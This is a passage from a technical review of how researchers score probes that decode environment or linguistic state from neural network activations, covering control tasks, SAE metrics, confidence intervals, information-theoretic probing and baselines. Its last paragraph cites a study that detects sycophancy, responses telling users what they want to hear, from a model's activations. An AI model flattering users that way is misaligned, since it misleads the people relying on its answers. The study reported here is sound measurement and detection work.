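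relative error = 100 × MAE / MAE of the control

In most conditions, the relative error was 0–7% for positions and 3–22% for velocities. But when the agents' networks saw only one video frame at a time, which contains no information about speed, the velocity error was about 130%, presumably because the decoder had fitted noise.

The same predictions look much worse when scored by relative error than by R², because R² uses squared errors. If the control predicts roughly the average and the errors have similar distributions, a relative error of 22% corresponds to an R² of about 1 − 0.22² = 0.95.

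A decoder can also have a good relative score but a large absolute error. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, decoded the locations of cities and countries from language models and reported 1 minus the ratio of the decoder's error to the control's. Their scores for locations ranged from 0.35 to 0.67, so the decoders' error was about a third to two thirds lower than the control's. Yet the predictions were off by 2,500 to 5,000 km on average, roughly accurate enough to identify the right continent.

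The ratio can even reverse a comparison between models. Liétard and colleagues decoded the populations of countries from six models with a linear decoder, training a separate control for each model. GPT-2 had the largest error but also the best relative score, because its control did so badly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider avoid this by training one control per quantity, with the true state as its input, and using it for every network. But a shared control can't measure how easily the decoder memorises a particular network's activations, which is what control tasks are for.

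### Scores from single features

All these scores assume that someone has trained a decoder on labelled states. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, scored chess and Othello networks in a different way. They used *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), which are trained without labels to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few "features" from a long list:

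*x* ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ + *b*

Here *x* is the hidden state, *d*ᵢ is the direction for feature *i*, *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how strongly that feature is active, and *b* is a constant. Each hidden state had 512 numbers, and each SAE had 4,096 or 8,192 features, most of them zero for any given position. Researchers hope that single features will correspond to things people can name. In a board game, they can check this against a list of properties such as "there is a white knight on f3".

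Karvonen and colleagues turn each feature into a yes-or-no detector that is on when the feature exceeds some fraction *t* of its highest value. They try values of *t* from 0 to 0.9. To compute *coverage*, they take the best F1 score that any feature achieves for each property on the list, then average these scores. The list has 768 properties for chess (twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 for Othello (two colours of disc on 64 squares).

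*Board reconstruction* combines features. It uses 1,000 games to find every feature with at least 95% precision for a property. On another 1,000 games, it predicts that the property holds whenever any of those features is on. The score is each board's F1, excluding empty squares, averaged over boards.

The two measures can differ widely. Suppose a white knight is on f3 in 100 positions, and four features each detect it in a different 25 of them, with no false alarms. Each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4. Together they find all 100 knights. The property then contributes 0.4 to coverage, but reconstruction gets it right every time. The best results show the same pattern:

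| Measure | SAE, random-weight network | SAE, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Most of the board can be recovered from high-precision features, but few properties have a dedicated feature. The low scores for random weights suggest that the SAEs capture something the networks learned.

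The two games have similar coverage, but this is a much better result for chess, where a feature that is always on would score far lower. If positions are drawn evenly from whole games of Othello, a disc of a given colour occupies a square about 27% of the time on average, so such a feature would have a coverage of about 0.4. In chess, at most 32 of the 768 properties hold at once, so its coverage would be no more than 0.08.

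Karvonen and colleagues point out that both measures depend on the researcher's list of board properties. An SAE whose features describe the board in other terms would get a low score, even if those terms were sensible. They also found that SAEs with 8,192 features outscored those with 4,096, a difference that did not show up in the usual measures of SAE quality. Some of that gain may come from the way they calculate coverage, which uses the best feature for each property, because a larger SAE has more features to choose from.

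Cao and colleagues used both measures in 2026 to compare eight types of SAE on Othello. They counted 192 properties because they added "this square is empty", so their coverage scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. The added properties are also easier to decode, because the four central squares start out occupied and any other square is occupied exactly when its name has appeared in the list of moves.

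Comparing SAEs fairly also requires a similar number of active features. At their default settings, the eight types averaged from 33 to 1,808 active features per position. Cao and colleagues picked a version of each with roughly 220, and reconstruction still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. The type of SAE may not explain the whole range, because five of the SAEs came from Karvonen and colleagues and had a different input scaling from the other three. All eight read the same layer, where a linear decoder got over 99% of squares right, so the network doesn't explain the range.

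### Which moments go into the test

A score also depends on the positions used to train and test the decoder. As with the walks on the grid, holding out whole games or episodes is safest. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider recorded 1,000 episodes of 100 steps and held out 20% of the episodes. If they had held out 20% of the individual steps instead, 96% of the test steps (1 − 0.2²) would have had the step just before or just after them in the training data. A decoder could then score well by memorising the training data and giving the answer for the nearest memorised step.

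This can inflate the score of a large nonlinear decoder more than that of a linear decoder with a few hundred parameters, which can't memorise much. Allchin and Cao and colleagues also split by episode or game, but none of these studies measured how much the other split would have raised the score.

Even splitting by game doesn't remove all the overlap. Othello has four legal first moves, each with three replies, so every test game begins with positions that also occur in training. Scores on early positions are therefore weak evidence of how well the decoder works on new boards.

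Drawing a new sample may not help much if the data files are sorted. The Othello games that Cao and colleagues used are in alphabetical order, and the standard loading procedure shuffles only a window of 10,000 games at a time. Changing the random seed replaced about 80% of the games, but the new ones came from the same small slice of the collection, so Cao and colleagues warn that a different seed is not a replication. The collection is also unbalanced because it was cut off at a fixed file size. One of the four opening moves begins only 11% of the games, although by symmetry it should begin 25%.

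The score also depends on whether the data come from the agent's own behaviour (*on-policy*) or from random actions (random play). Allchin trained agents to steer a small machine whose internal state they couldn't see, then decoded that state from the same frozen networks on both kinds of data. For a machine that tracks a number's remainder after division by five, recovery was 0.48 on-policy and 0.26 in random play.

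A successful agent spends more time in some states than in others, and its habits can make the state easier to guess from the last few steps. Across 153 machines, Allchin's agents visited at least 93% of states on average, so the difference came mostly from how often they visited each state. Subtracting the majority class doesn't fully correct for this. With random play, ten more machines fell below a recovery of 0.5, and four rose above it.

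On-policy scores are more relevant for monitoring an agent in ordinary use, whereas random play is a better test of whether the network tracks the state in general. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used random actions with occasional energetic bursts to reach a wide range of positions and speeds. Prediction errors in their cart-and-pole simulation were largest at high speeds, so evaluating only calm episodes would have given smaller errors in physical units. It could also have lowered R², for the same reason as with the controller that keeps its pole upright.

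### How far the score could move

The score will change somewhat if the experiment is repeated with different test episodes, a newly trained decoder or a newly trained network. A *confidence interval* describes the range of this variation, but usually includes only one or two of these three sources.

Researchers can use the *bootstrap* to estimate how much the score depends on which episodes are in the test set. They randomly draw the same number of episodes from the test set, with replacement, and recompute the score. After about a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives a 95% confidence interval. Drawing whole episodes is important because steps within an episode may not be independent. With 100 episodes of 100 steps and an accuracy of 0.80, the standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000) = 0.004 if all the steps were independent. If the decoder is either right or wrong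 for an entire episode, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, ten times larger.

To account for variation in the decoder, Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, trained each decoder 50 times and calculated a 99% confidence interval for the average score. They decoded properties of sentences from vectors and compared the results with those of decoders trained on random vectors, which could learn only how common each category was. Their score was the probability that the decoder ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On one task, vectors from the word-embedding method GloVe scored 0.502 ± 0.002 and random vectors scored 0.499 ± 0.002, so the intervals overlapped. On another, GloVe scored 0.529 ± 0.002 and random vectors again scored 0.499 ± 0.002, a difference that is statistically clear but tiny.

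Klubička and Kelleher treat overlapping intervals as no significant difference. This rule is cautious because two intervals of equal width separate only when their averages differ by twice the margin of error, while a direct test of the difference requires only about 1.4 times the margin.

Their intervals are narrow because they cover only the randomness in training the decoder and generating the noise. Retraining the network can change the result far more. For the machine with five remainders, Allchin reports that accuracy exceeded the majority-class baseline by 0.24 ± 0.16 over five networks trained from different random seeds. In a smaller run with three networks, the figure was 0.17 ± 0.16. The first margin is a 95% confidence interval and the second is a standard deviation, so they are not directly comparable.

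Training networks takes a lot of compute, so studies often have only a few. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained four per condition and bootstrapped over them. A bootstrap interval from four networks can't extend beyond the best and worst scores, and it is typically about half as wide as the standard t-interval. With so few networks, apparent differences between architectures can easily be due to chance.

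Choosing the best result after seeing the test scores adds a bias that none of these intervals include. If eight layers are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 0.04, the highest score will be about 0.06 too high on average. In practice, the layers share test episodes, so their errors are partly correlated and the bias is smaller. It can also be negligible. Cao and colleagues found per-square accuracies of 0.9940, 0.9948 and 0.9943 in the last three layers, so it hardly mattered which they chose. Choosing the layer on separate validation episodes, as Allchin did for the language models, and using the test episodes only once generally avoids the bias.

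The same problem affects any other setting chosen by its score. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 500 SAEs for each game, and the scores in the table are the best ones. The board reconstruction formula in their paper also takes the best threshold separately for each test board, which requires knowing the true board. If the code follows the formula, the reconstruction scores are somewhat too high. Cao and colleagues use a single threshold for all properties in their later version of coverage.

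A *permutation test* checks whether a score could have arisen without any link between hidden states and environment states. The experimenter shuffles the true states, trains and tests the decoder again, and repeats this many times. If *k* of *B* shuffled scores are at least as good as the real one, the *p*-value is (*k* + 1) / (*B* + 1). The lowest possible *p*-value with ten shuffles is therefore 1/11, or about 0.09, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 shuffles. Liétard and colleagues shuffled ten times, which was enough for the average they needed but too few for a test at the usual 0.05 level.

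For games and episodes, the experimenter should exchange whole sequences of states between episodes of equal length. Shuffling individual steps would break up the slow changes within each episode and make the real score look more exceptional than it is. Exchanging whole sequences also keeps each state at its original step number, so a decoder that relies only on the step number will score equally well on the shuffled data. A low *p*-value then means that the hidden states contain information about the environment beyond the step number. However, a network that only copies its list of moves into its hidden states would also produce a low *p*-value.

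## How much of the score is the decoder's own work

A decoder that recovers the board from a copied list of moves has itself computed the board. How well it can do this depends on its size and the number of training examples. Researchers estimate the decoder's contribution in several ways, and they disagree about whether it is a problem.

### What a large decoder can learn

Let *x* be everything the network has received so far, *h* = *g*(*x*) its hidden state, and *s* = *f*(*x*) the environment state. Suppose the encoding *g* is lossless, meaning that two different inputs never produce the same hidden state. Then *g* has an inverse, and

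*s* = *f*(*x*) = *f*(*g*⁻¹(*h*))

If the hidden state keeps different inputs distinct, and the inputs determine the environment state, then the environment state is a function of the hidden state, even if the network never computed it. Such encodings are not rare. Activations are real numbers, which leaves plenty of room to keep inputs apart, and a wide layer with random weights often does so. A neural network with enough hidden units can approximate practically any function, so a large decoder can learn to compute the environment state itself from enough examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) starts from this problem.

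Getting enough examples is hard for long walks, though. On the five-by-five grid there are at most 4⁵ = 1,024 walks of five steps, and a decoder that trains on several thousand walks can memorise the answer for nearly all of them. For sixteen steps the limit is 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, so the decoder has to learn a rule that works on walks outside its training set. Whether it learns one depends on how the hidden state encodes the input.

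Decoders of ordinary size can fail even when the input determines the state. In the preprint *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained two groups of small networks on strings of brackets. One group had to predict the type of the innermost open bracket, and the other the nesting depth, reduced to two categories. Jiang then decoded the innermost bracket's type from both groups, at positions where neither the bracket counts nor the last four symbols revealed it. In the third of four layers, a linear decoder was right 96.1% of the time on transformers from the first group and 56.0% on those from the second, compared with 50% for guessing. A decoder with a hidden layer did no better on the second group (52.5%). Either those networks had discarded the bracket's type or they stored it in a form that neither decoder could learn to read. The difference between the groups disappeared in larger pretrained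 networks when Jiang compared them at equal task accuracy, so it may not be general.

### Random labels as a test of the decoder

Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring a decoder's capacity with a *control task*, which uses the same inputs and set of labels as the real task but assigns the labels at random. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the decoder chooses one of 45 grammatical categories for each word in a sentence. The hidden states came from ELMo, a 2018 language model that turns each word into a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence.

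The control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn according to the real tags' frequencies. The word keeps that tag in every sentence. If "market" is assigned the tag for a past-tense verb, it has that tag throughout the training and test data. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help with this task, so a decoder can solve it only by identifying the word from the hidden state and memorising its tag. The decoder's best possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

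*Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it for linear probes and for MLPs with one or two hidden layers, which by default had 1,000 units each:

| Probe | Setting | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | Default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | Default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
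| Linear | Dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | Dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | Dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| Linear | Rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 10 units per layer | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

At the default settings, the linear probe and the smaller MLP differ by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random ones. The MLP can memorise nearly the whole vocabulary, so its accuracy on real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo. But the linear probe also learns 71.2% of the random tags, so even a linear decoder can memorise a good deal.

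Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to keep probes simple, but it made both MLPs slightly less selective. It is meant to narrow the gap between training and test performance. Each word has the same random tag in both sets, so a decoder that has memorised the vocabulary has no such gap. Shrinking the hidden layers to 10 units worked much better and lowered real accuracy by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also worked much better, because the real tags follow general rules that take fewer examples to learn than the random tags do.

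Parameter count alone does not predict selectivity. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 numbers and there are 45 tags, so the rank-10 linear probe and the MLP with one hidden layer of 10 units both have 10 × (1,024 + 45) = 10,690 weights. But the MLP learned 80.6% of the random tags, while the linear probe learned 64.0%.

The errors on real tags also differed. The MLP often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP, rather than ELMo, combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a name.

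Larger decoders had a clearer advantage on a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends. The simplest probe, a bilinear one that compares pairs of words, scored 89.0%, and the MLPs scored 92.3% and 93.9%. In the control task, each vocabulary word was randomly assigned to point always to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The bilinear probe's selectivity was 6.6 (the paper's running text gives 16.7, which is the figure with dropout). The smaller MLP's was −0.7, meaning that it scored higher on the random rules than on the grammar. This counts less against the MLP than a negative selectivity would in the tagging task, because there are only three rules to memorise here instead of 45 tags, and selectivities from different tasks are not on the same scale.

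### Comparing layers

Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Hewitt and Liang applied the same linear probe to both of ELMo's layers and to an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. The middle column is the difference between their reported accuracy and selectivity:

| Source of the hidden states | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
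| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The first layer's accuracy is 0.6 points higher than the second's, which is barely better than the untrained network's, but the second layer's selectivity is 5.4 points higher than the first's. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that a word's identity strongly predicts its part of speech and is easier to decode from the first layer. A probe on the second layer reaches almost the same accuracy with less access to word identity, so it presumably relies more on information that ELMo computed from context.

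However, the second layer's advantage comes entirely from its lower score on random tags. This makes its part-of-speech score harder to attribute to the decoder memorising the vocabulary, but it doesn't show that the layer represents parts of speech better.

### Control tasks for games and simulators

This kind of control task works only if words recur, because the decoder has to learn the random tag for "market" in training and reuse it in the test. Complete move histories in Othello rarely recur after the opening. If every history got its own random board, no decoder could predict the boards in new games, and selectivity would be close to accuracy minus chance.

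The experimenter therefore has to attach the random labels to a part of the input that recurs, such as the last few moves. On the grid, the last four moves have at most 4⁴ = 256 combinations, and the experimenter could assign each one a random cell. A decoder that does well on this task can identify the recent moves and look up an arbitrary answer, so it might be doing the same on the real task. If it does badly on the random cells but well on the real ones, a lookup table for recent moves is unlikely to explain its score on the real task.

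Time steps also recur, because every episode has a tenth step. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026), a preprint about language models that reason in writing before they answer, includes two controls for time. Mehrafarin and Konstas copied hidden states from the written reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer at once, and noted which ones led to a correct answer. They then used linear probes to predict this outcome from the hidden state. Earlier hidden states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe might just learn where in the text a hidden state came from.

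In one control, all hidden states at a given position get the same random label. Probes can learn these labels only by recovering the position. The other control shuffles the real labels among the hidden states at each position, so the success rate at every position stays the same but its link to particular questions disappears. The table gives averages over 25 tasks, using the same ranking score as Klubička and Kelleher (guessing gives 0.5):

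| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The probes can tell positions apart to some extent, but knowing the success rate at each position accounts for only about 0.05 and 0.03, so most of the real score must come from something else. At least one failure is not visible in the averages. On a causal judgement task, Qwen's probe scored 0.524, slightly below its control with one random label per position.

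Jiang swapped whole series of labels between sequences, as in the permutation test for episodes, so the labels kept their timing and order. Decoders trained on the swapped labels predicted nesting depth correctly about 24% of the time, compared with 100% for decoders trained on the real labels. The 24% is well above the 9% expected from guessing among eleven depths, but no better than guessing from position alone.

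Position therefore can't explain the real score, but the decoder's own arithmetic still could. As Jiang points out, nesting depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. A linear decoder can do this subtraction on any layer that keeps running counts of the two symbols.

### When a network makes random labels easy

Control tasks assume that only the decoder can be responsible for success on random labels. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, challenged this assumption with an experiment on GPT-2, an early language model. They compared two ordinary probes with a different method, in which they trained a string of 200 artificial input vectors that made GPT-2 itself output a word's part of speech. They ran all three methods on trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights:

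| Method | Real tags, trained (%) | Random tags, trained (%) | Selectivity, trained | Real tags, random weights (%) | Random tags, random weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting has the worst selectivity on the trained network, but on random weights it does hardly better than always giving the most common tag (12.58%), which suggests that it can learn very little without help from the network. The MLP probe's score on random tags falls from 69.58% to 45.71% when GPT-2's weights are random, although the probe's architecture is the same. Part of the higher score must therefore come from GPT-2, perhaps because trained layers make words easier to tell apart.

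Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a control task depends on the network as well as the decoder. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of two layers supports this, since the same linear probe learned 71.2% of the random tags from one layer and 65.2% from the other. So low selectivity can mean that the decoder is too powerful, or that the layer makes its inputs easy to identify.

The random-weight test gives less clear support for prompting. The trained vectors work by steering GPT-2's own layers, and with random weights there is nothing useful to steer. Their failure in this test therefore doesn't show that they contribute little when GPT-2 has its learned weights. Li and colleagues also say they can't rule out that the vectors learn part of the task themselves.

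### The case for the strongest decoder

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues rejected the preference for simple decoders in 2020, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate the mutual information between the hidden state and a property, here the environment state. Any decoder that outputs probabilities gives a lower bound:

I(*s*;*h*) ≥ H(*s*) − CE

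H(*s*) is the entropy of the environment state, the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the hidden state. CE is the decoder's cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the true state. If a lamp is on half the time, H(*s*) is 1 bit. A decoder that always gives the lamp's true state a probability of 0.8 has a cross-entropy of 0.32 bits, so the hidden state contains at least 1 − 0.32 = 0.68 bits about the lamp.

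A better decoder has a lower cross-entropy and gives a tighter bound, so on this view researchers should use the best decoder they can train. A linear decoder that misses information only underestimates how much is there. It also isn't a problem if the decoder "learns the task", because a decoder can't predict the state of new cases without information about them.

Even a perfect estimate of the mutual information I(*s*;*h*) could show only whether a layer has lost information about the board, not whether the network has worked out the board from the moves. The hidden state depends on the environment only through the input, so I(*s*;*h*) ≤ I(*s*;*x*) by the data processing inequality, with equality if the encoding is lossless. Every lossless layer of every network, including layers with random weights, therefore contains exactly the same information about the board as the list of moves.

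Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, a preprint on image classifiers, used a set of small test problems to calculate exactly how much information an encoding kept about a 3×3 black-and-white image patch. There are only 512 such patches, and the preprint treats any real-valued encoding as keeping all of them distinct, so every encoding would have kept the same amount of information. They had to add random noise to the activations to get a quantity that differed between encodings.

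### Information that a given decoder can use

In *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, also from 2020, Xu, Zhao and colleagues put the limits of the decoder into the definition. They choose a family *V* of allowed decoders, such as all linear ones, and define

H_V(*s*|*h*) = the lowest expected cross-entropy of any decoder in *V* that sees *h*

I_V(*h*→*s*) = H_V(*s*|∅) − H_V(*s*|*h*)

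H_V(*s*|∅) is the lowest cross-entropy that a decoder in the family *V* can reach without the hidden state. Subtracting the lowest cross-entropy that a decoder in *V* can reach with the hidden state gives the *usable information*, or *V*-information, which measures how much the hidden state improves the predictions of decoders in this family. If *V* contains every possible decoder, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

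Suppose the lamp has two switches, *a* and *b*, each up (1) or down (0) with equal probability, and is on when exactly one switch is up. In an early layer, the hidden state is just (*a*, *b*). It determines the lamp's state, so the mutual information between the two is 1 bit. But no weighted sum of *a* and *b* separates "exactly one" from "none or both", so the best linear decoder always assigns a probability of 50% to "on". Its cross-entropy is 1 bit, so the information usable by linear decoders is 0.

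If the next layer adds the product *ab* to the hidden state, the lamp's state can be written as the weighted sum *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, and usable information rises to 1 bit. The mutual information was already 1 bit. Usable information can thus increase from one layer to the next, which the data processing inequality rules out for mutual information. The increase corresponds to computation that the network did.

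If every decoder in *V* is linear and predicts a normal distribution with the same fixed variance, its cross-entropy is the squared error times a constant, plus another constant. Usable information is then proportional to R² times the variance of the state. Spiridonov and colleagues accordingly describe their R² scores as relative to the decoder. In their small test problems, when the decoder was optimal, these scores ranked encodings almost exactly as mutual information did (a rank correlation of 0.97). The rankings matched less closely when they restricted the decoder.

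The definition doesn't specify which decoder family to use. With an MLP large enough to compute "exactly one" itself, the early layer would also have 1 bit of usable information, and the increase would disappear. Xu and colleagues make the dependence on the decoder explicit, but researchers still have to argue that the family they chose suits the question. A variant called conditional probing takes a baseline, such as the raw input, and subtracts the information that the same family can extract from it.

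### The cost of learning the decoder

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include the decoder's complexity in the score instead of fixing its size in advance. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have all the hidden states, but only the sender knows the true labels. The *description length* is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. A good decoder lets the sender use fewer bits for the labels, but the receiver needs the decoder too.

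The *online code* does this without sending any weights. Both sides agree on the decoder's architecture, its random seed and its training procedure. The sender transmits a first block of labels with no decoder at all. Both sides then train the same decoder on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. For *K* possible labels and blocks ending at *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*_S, the total is

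L = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels *t*ᵢ + 1 to *t*ᵢ₊₁ | their hidden states)

where *p*ᵢ is the decoder trained on the first *t*ᵢ labels, and the sum runs from *i* = 1 to *S* − 1. An invented example with 1,600 labels and two possible states shows how this penalises memorising:

| Labels sent | Decoder trained on | Bits per label, real task | Bits per label, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
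| 1–100 | nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101–200 | 100 labels | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 201–400 | 200 labels | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 401–800 | 400 labels | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 labels | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total bits | | 370 | 700 |

By the last block, the decoders predict equally well, and their accuracy would probably be the same. But the random labels took almost twice as many bits to send because the decoder needed far more examples to learn them.

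The *variational code* charges for the weights directly:

L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σᵢ log₂ *p*_θ(*s*ᵢ|*h*ᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over the decoder's weights θ that both sides agree on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, and the expectation is over weights drawn from β. The first term is the number of bits needed to move from α to β, and the second is the number needed to encode the labels. Training minimises the sum, so the decoder gets more complex only where that reduces the second term by more than it increases the first.

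Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with the larger MLP, which has two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives results for real and random tags, with the online code in kilobits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random (%) | Online code, real / random |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

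Sending the real tags without a decoder would take about 5,100 kilobits. On the word vectors, the MLP was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but needed nearly twice as many bits to send them. Voita and Titov tried ten decoder settings on this layer. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the real tags had the shorter description in all ten.

The variational code gave similar totals and also pruned units that added more to the code length than they saved. On the first layer, the decoder for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, and the one for random tags kept 272 and 260. Hewitt and Liang also found small decoders preferable, but they did so by trying different sizes, whereas the variational code sets the size during training.

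However, the two approaches rank ELMo's layers differently. Selectivity is higher for the second layer, but the real tags have their shortest description with the first. Both results can be right because the approaches measure different things. Parts of speech are quicker to learn from the first layer, perhaps because words are easier to identify there, and description length counts that advantage in full.

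Description length also depends on the amount of data. If the decoders in the invented example had to send another 8,400 labels at 0.1 bits each, the totals would rise to 1,210 and 1,540 bits. The random labels would then take 27% more bits instead of 89% more. The bits needed to learn a decoder matter less as the dataset grows, so a comparison between two networks is fair only if it uses the same number of labels in the same blocks.

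### Choosing a decoder

The best decoder depends on the claim. A powerful decoder is fine for a monitor such as the robot alarm. But if the claim is that the network has put the state into a convenient form, a powerful decoder can hide the difference the researcher wants to measure.

A linear decoder is the natural starting point. It was the most selective type in Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiments, even without tuning, and it takes little compute to train. But it can miss information that a network stores nonlinearly. Its number of weights also grows with the width of the layer, so linear decoders can be more complex for some networks than for others.

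A capacity ladder, a series of decoders of increasing size, shows how much the result depends on this choice. Spiridonov and colleagues built one for decoders that reconstruct what a layer received from what it put out. They began with the best linear decoder and added a hidden layer that was 1, 4 or 16 times as wide as the layer's output. Before running the study, they required that going from 4 to 16 change R² by less than 0.01 in at least 80% of cases. Only 63% passed, and the failures were all in layers that compress their input. A requirement that decoders score below 0.1 on shuffled targets in at least 90% of cases also failed, at 58%. (Positive scores on shuffled targets are odd, since nothing learned from them should carry over to new data. The way the total variance is calculated may be partly responsible.)

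Comparisons between trained and random weights depended less on the choice of decoder than absolute scores did. Between the linear decoder and the widest one, the difference in score kept its sign in 18 of 20 cases, and its size changed by a median of 0.010. If a result holds across the full range of decoders like this, the dispute over decoder complexity hardly matters for it.

A score that keeps rising as the decoder gets larger is harder to interpret. Jiang found that an MLP beat a linear decoder by at most 0.75 points in the layers where the state had become readable, but by about 6 points for nesting depth in the first layer of a network called Mamba. Jiang interprets this as evidence that early layers store the state partly in a nonlinear form, which later layers make linear. The MLP might also be finishing a calculation that the first layer had only begun. Running a control task at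 each decoder size would show how much the larger decoder can memorise, but not whether it can finish such a calculation, which is a different ability.

Description length is most useful when several decoders reach nearly the same accuracy, because it still reflects how many examples each one needed. Computing it with the online code only requires training the usual decoder on subsets of increasing size. It is less useful for comparing results across studies, because it depends on the dataset, the subset sizes and the training procedure.

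A network that copies its input can pass all these tests if the state is as easy to compute as the walker's position on the open grid. In that case, a linear decoder learns the weights from few examples, so the description is short. It can't fit cells assigned at random to all the combinations of four moves, so selectivity is high. A larger decoder adds nothing because the linear one is already perfect. Detecting the copying requires a comparison with the same decoder trained on the raw moves.

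## Baselines and ceilings for a decoding score

To find out how much the trained network contributes to a decoding score, researchers compare it with what a decoder can achieve without that network. Five baselines are common:

| Baseline | What it has to work with | What a higher score excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | How common each state is | Some states are much more common than others |
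| Copy of the previous state | The true state one step earlier | The environment changes slowly |
| Raw input | The network's input, with the same decoder | The input already shows the state |
| Surface features | Simple summaries of the input, such as word counts | The state leaves obvious traces in the input |
| Untrained network | The same architecture with random weights | The architecture alone makes the state readable |

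### Guessing, copying and reading the input

Metrics such as R² and recovery already correct for a constant guess, but not for an environment that changes slowly. A typical chess move changes two squares, so repeating the previous board gets 62 of 64 squares right, or 97%. Guessing that every square is empty gets 50% in the opening position. A decoder with 95% accuracy per square is far above that 50%, but it does worse than repeating the previous board.

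For a continuous quantity whose average and variance stay constant over time, using the previous value as the prediction gives R² = 2*r* − 1, where *r* is the correlation between consecutive values. If *r* is 0.99, this baseline has an R² of 0.98.

A decoder can score below this baseline even if the network tracks the state fairly well, because the baseline receives a true state that the network may never have received as input. If the baseline also received the latest move, its score in chess would be perfect and no decoder could exceed it.

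The raw-input baseline, the same decoder trained on the network's input, is the one that would expose the copying network on the open grid.

With language models, the input is text, and researchers usually summarise it before training the baseline. The most common summary, TF-IDF, counts the words in each text (often pairs of words too) and gives less weight to those that occur in many texts. A linear classifier then predicts the label from the counts. Such classifiers can be surprisingly good:

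| What the decoder predicts | Chance (%) | Word counts (%) | Hidden state (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of ten emotions a text describes | 10.0 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| Which of six levels of thinking a question calls for | 16.7 | 73 | 90 |

The emotion results come from *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) and the question results from *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026). Word counts alone achieve 83% of the hidden state's improvement over chance on emotions, and 77% on questions. *From Encoding to Generation* also reports a control with shuffled labels, which scored 10.6%, 53 points below the hidden state. A probe on the model's word vectors, before any of its layers, scored 54.5%, so the layers add about nine of those 53 points.

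A probe's margin over a simple text baseline can be even smaller. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) decodes whether a response tells users what they want to hear. For responses from Gemma-3-12B, a baseline using word counts scored 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions (guessing gives 0.5). The probe on the model's activations scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher.

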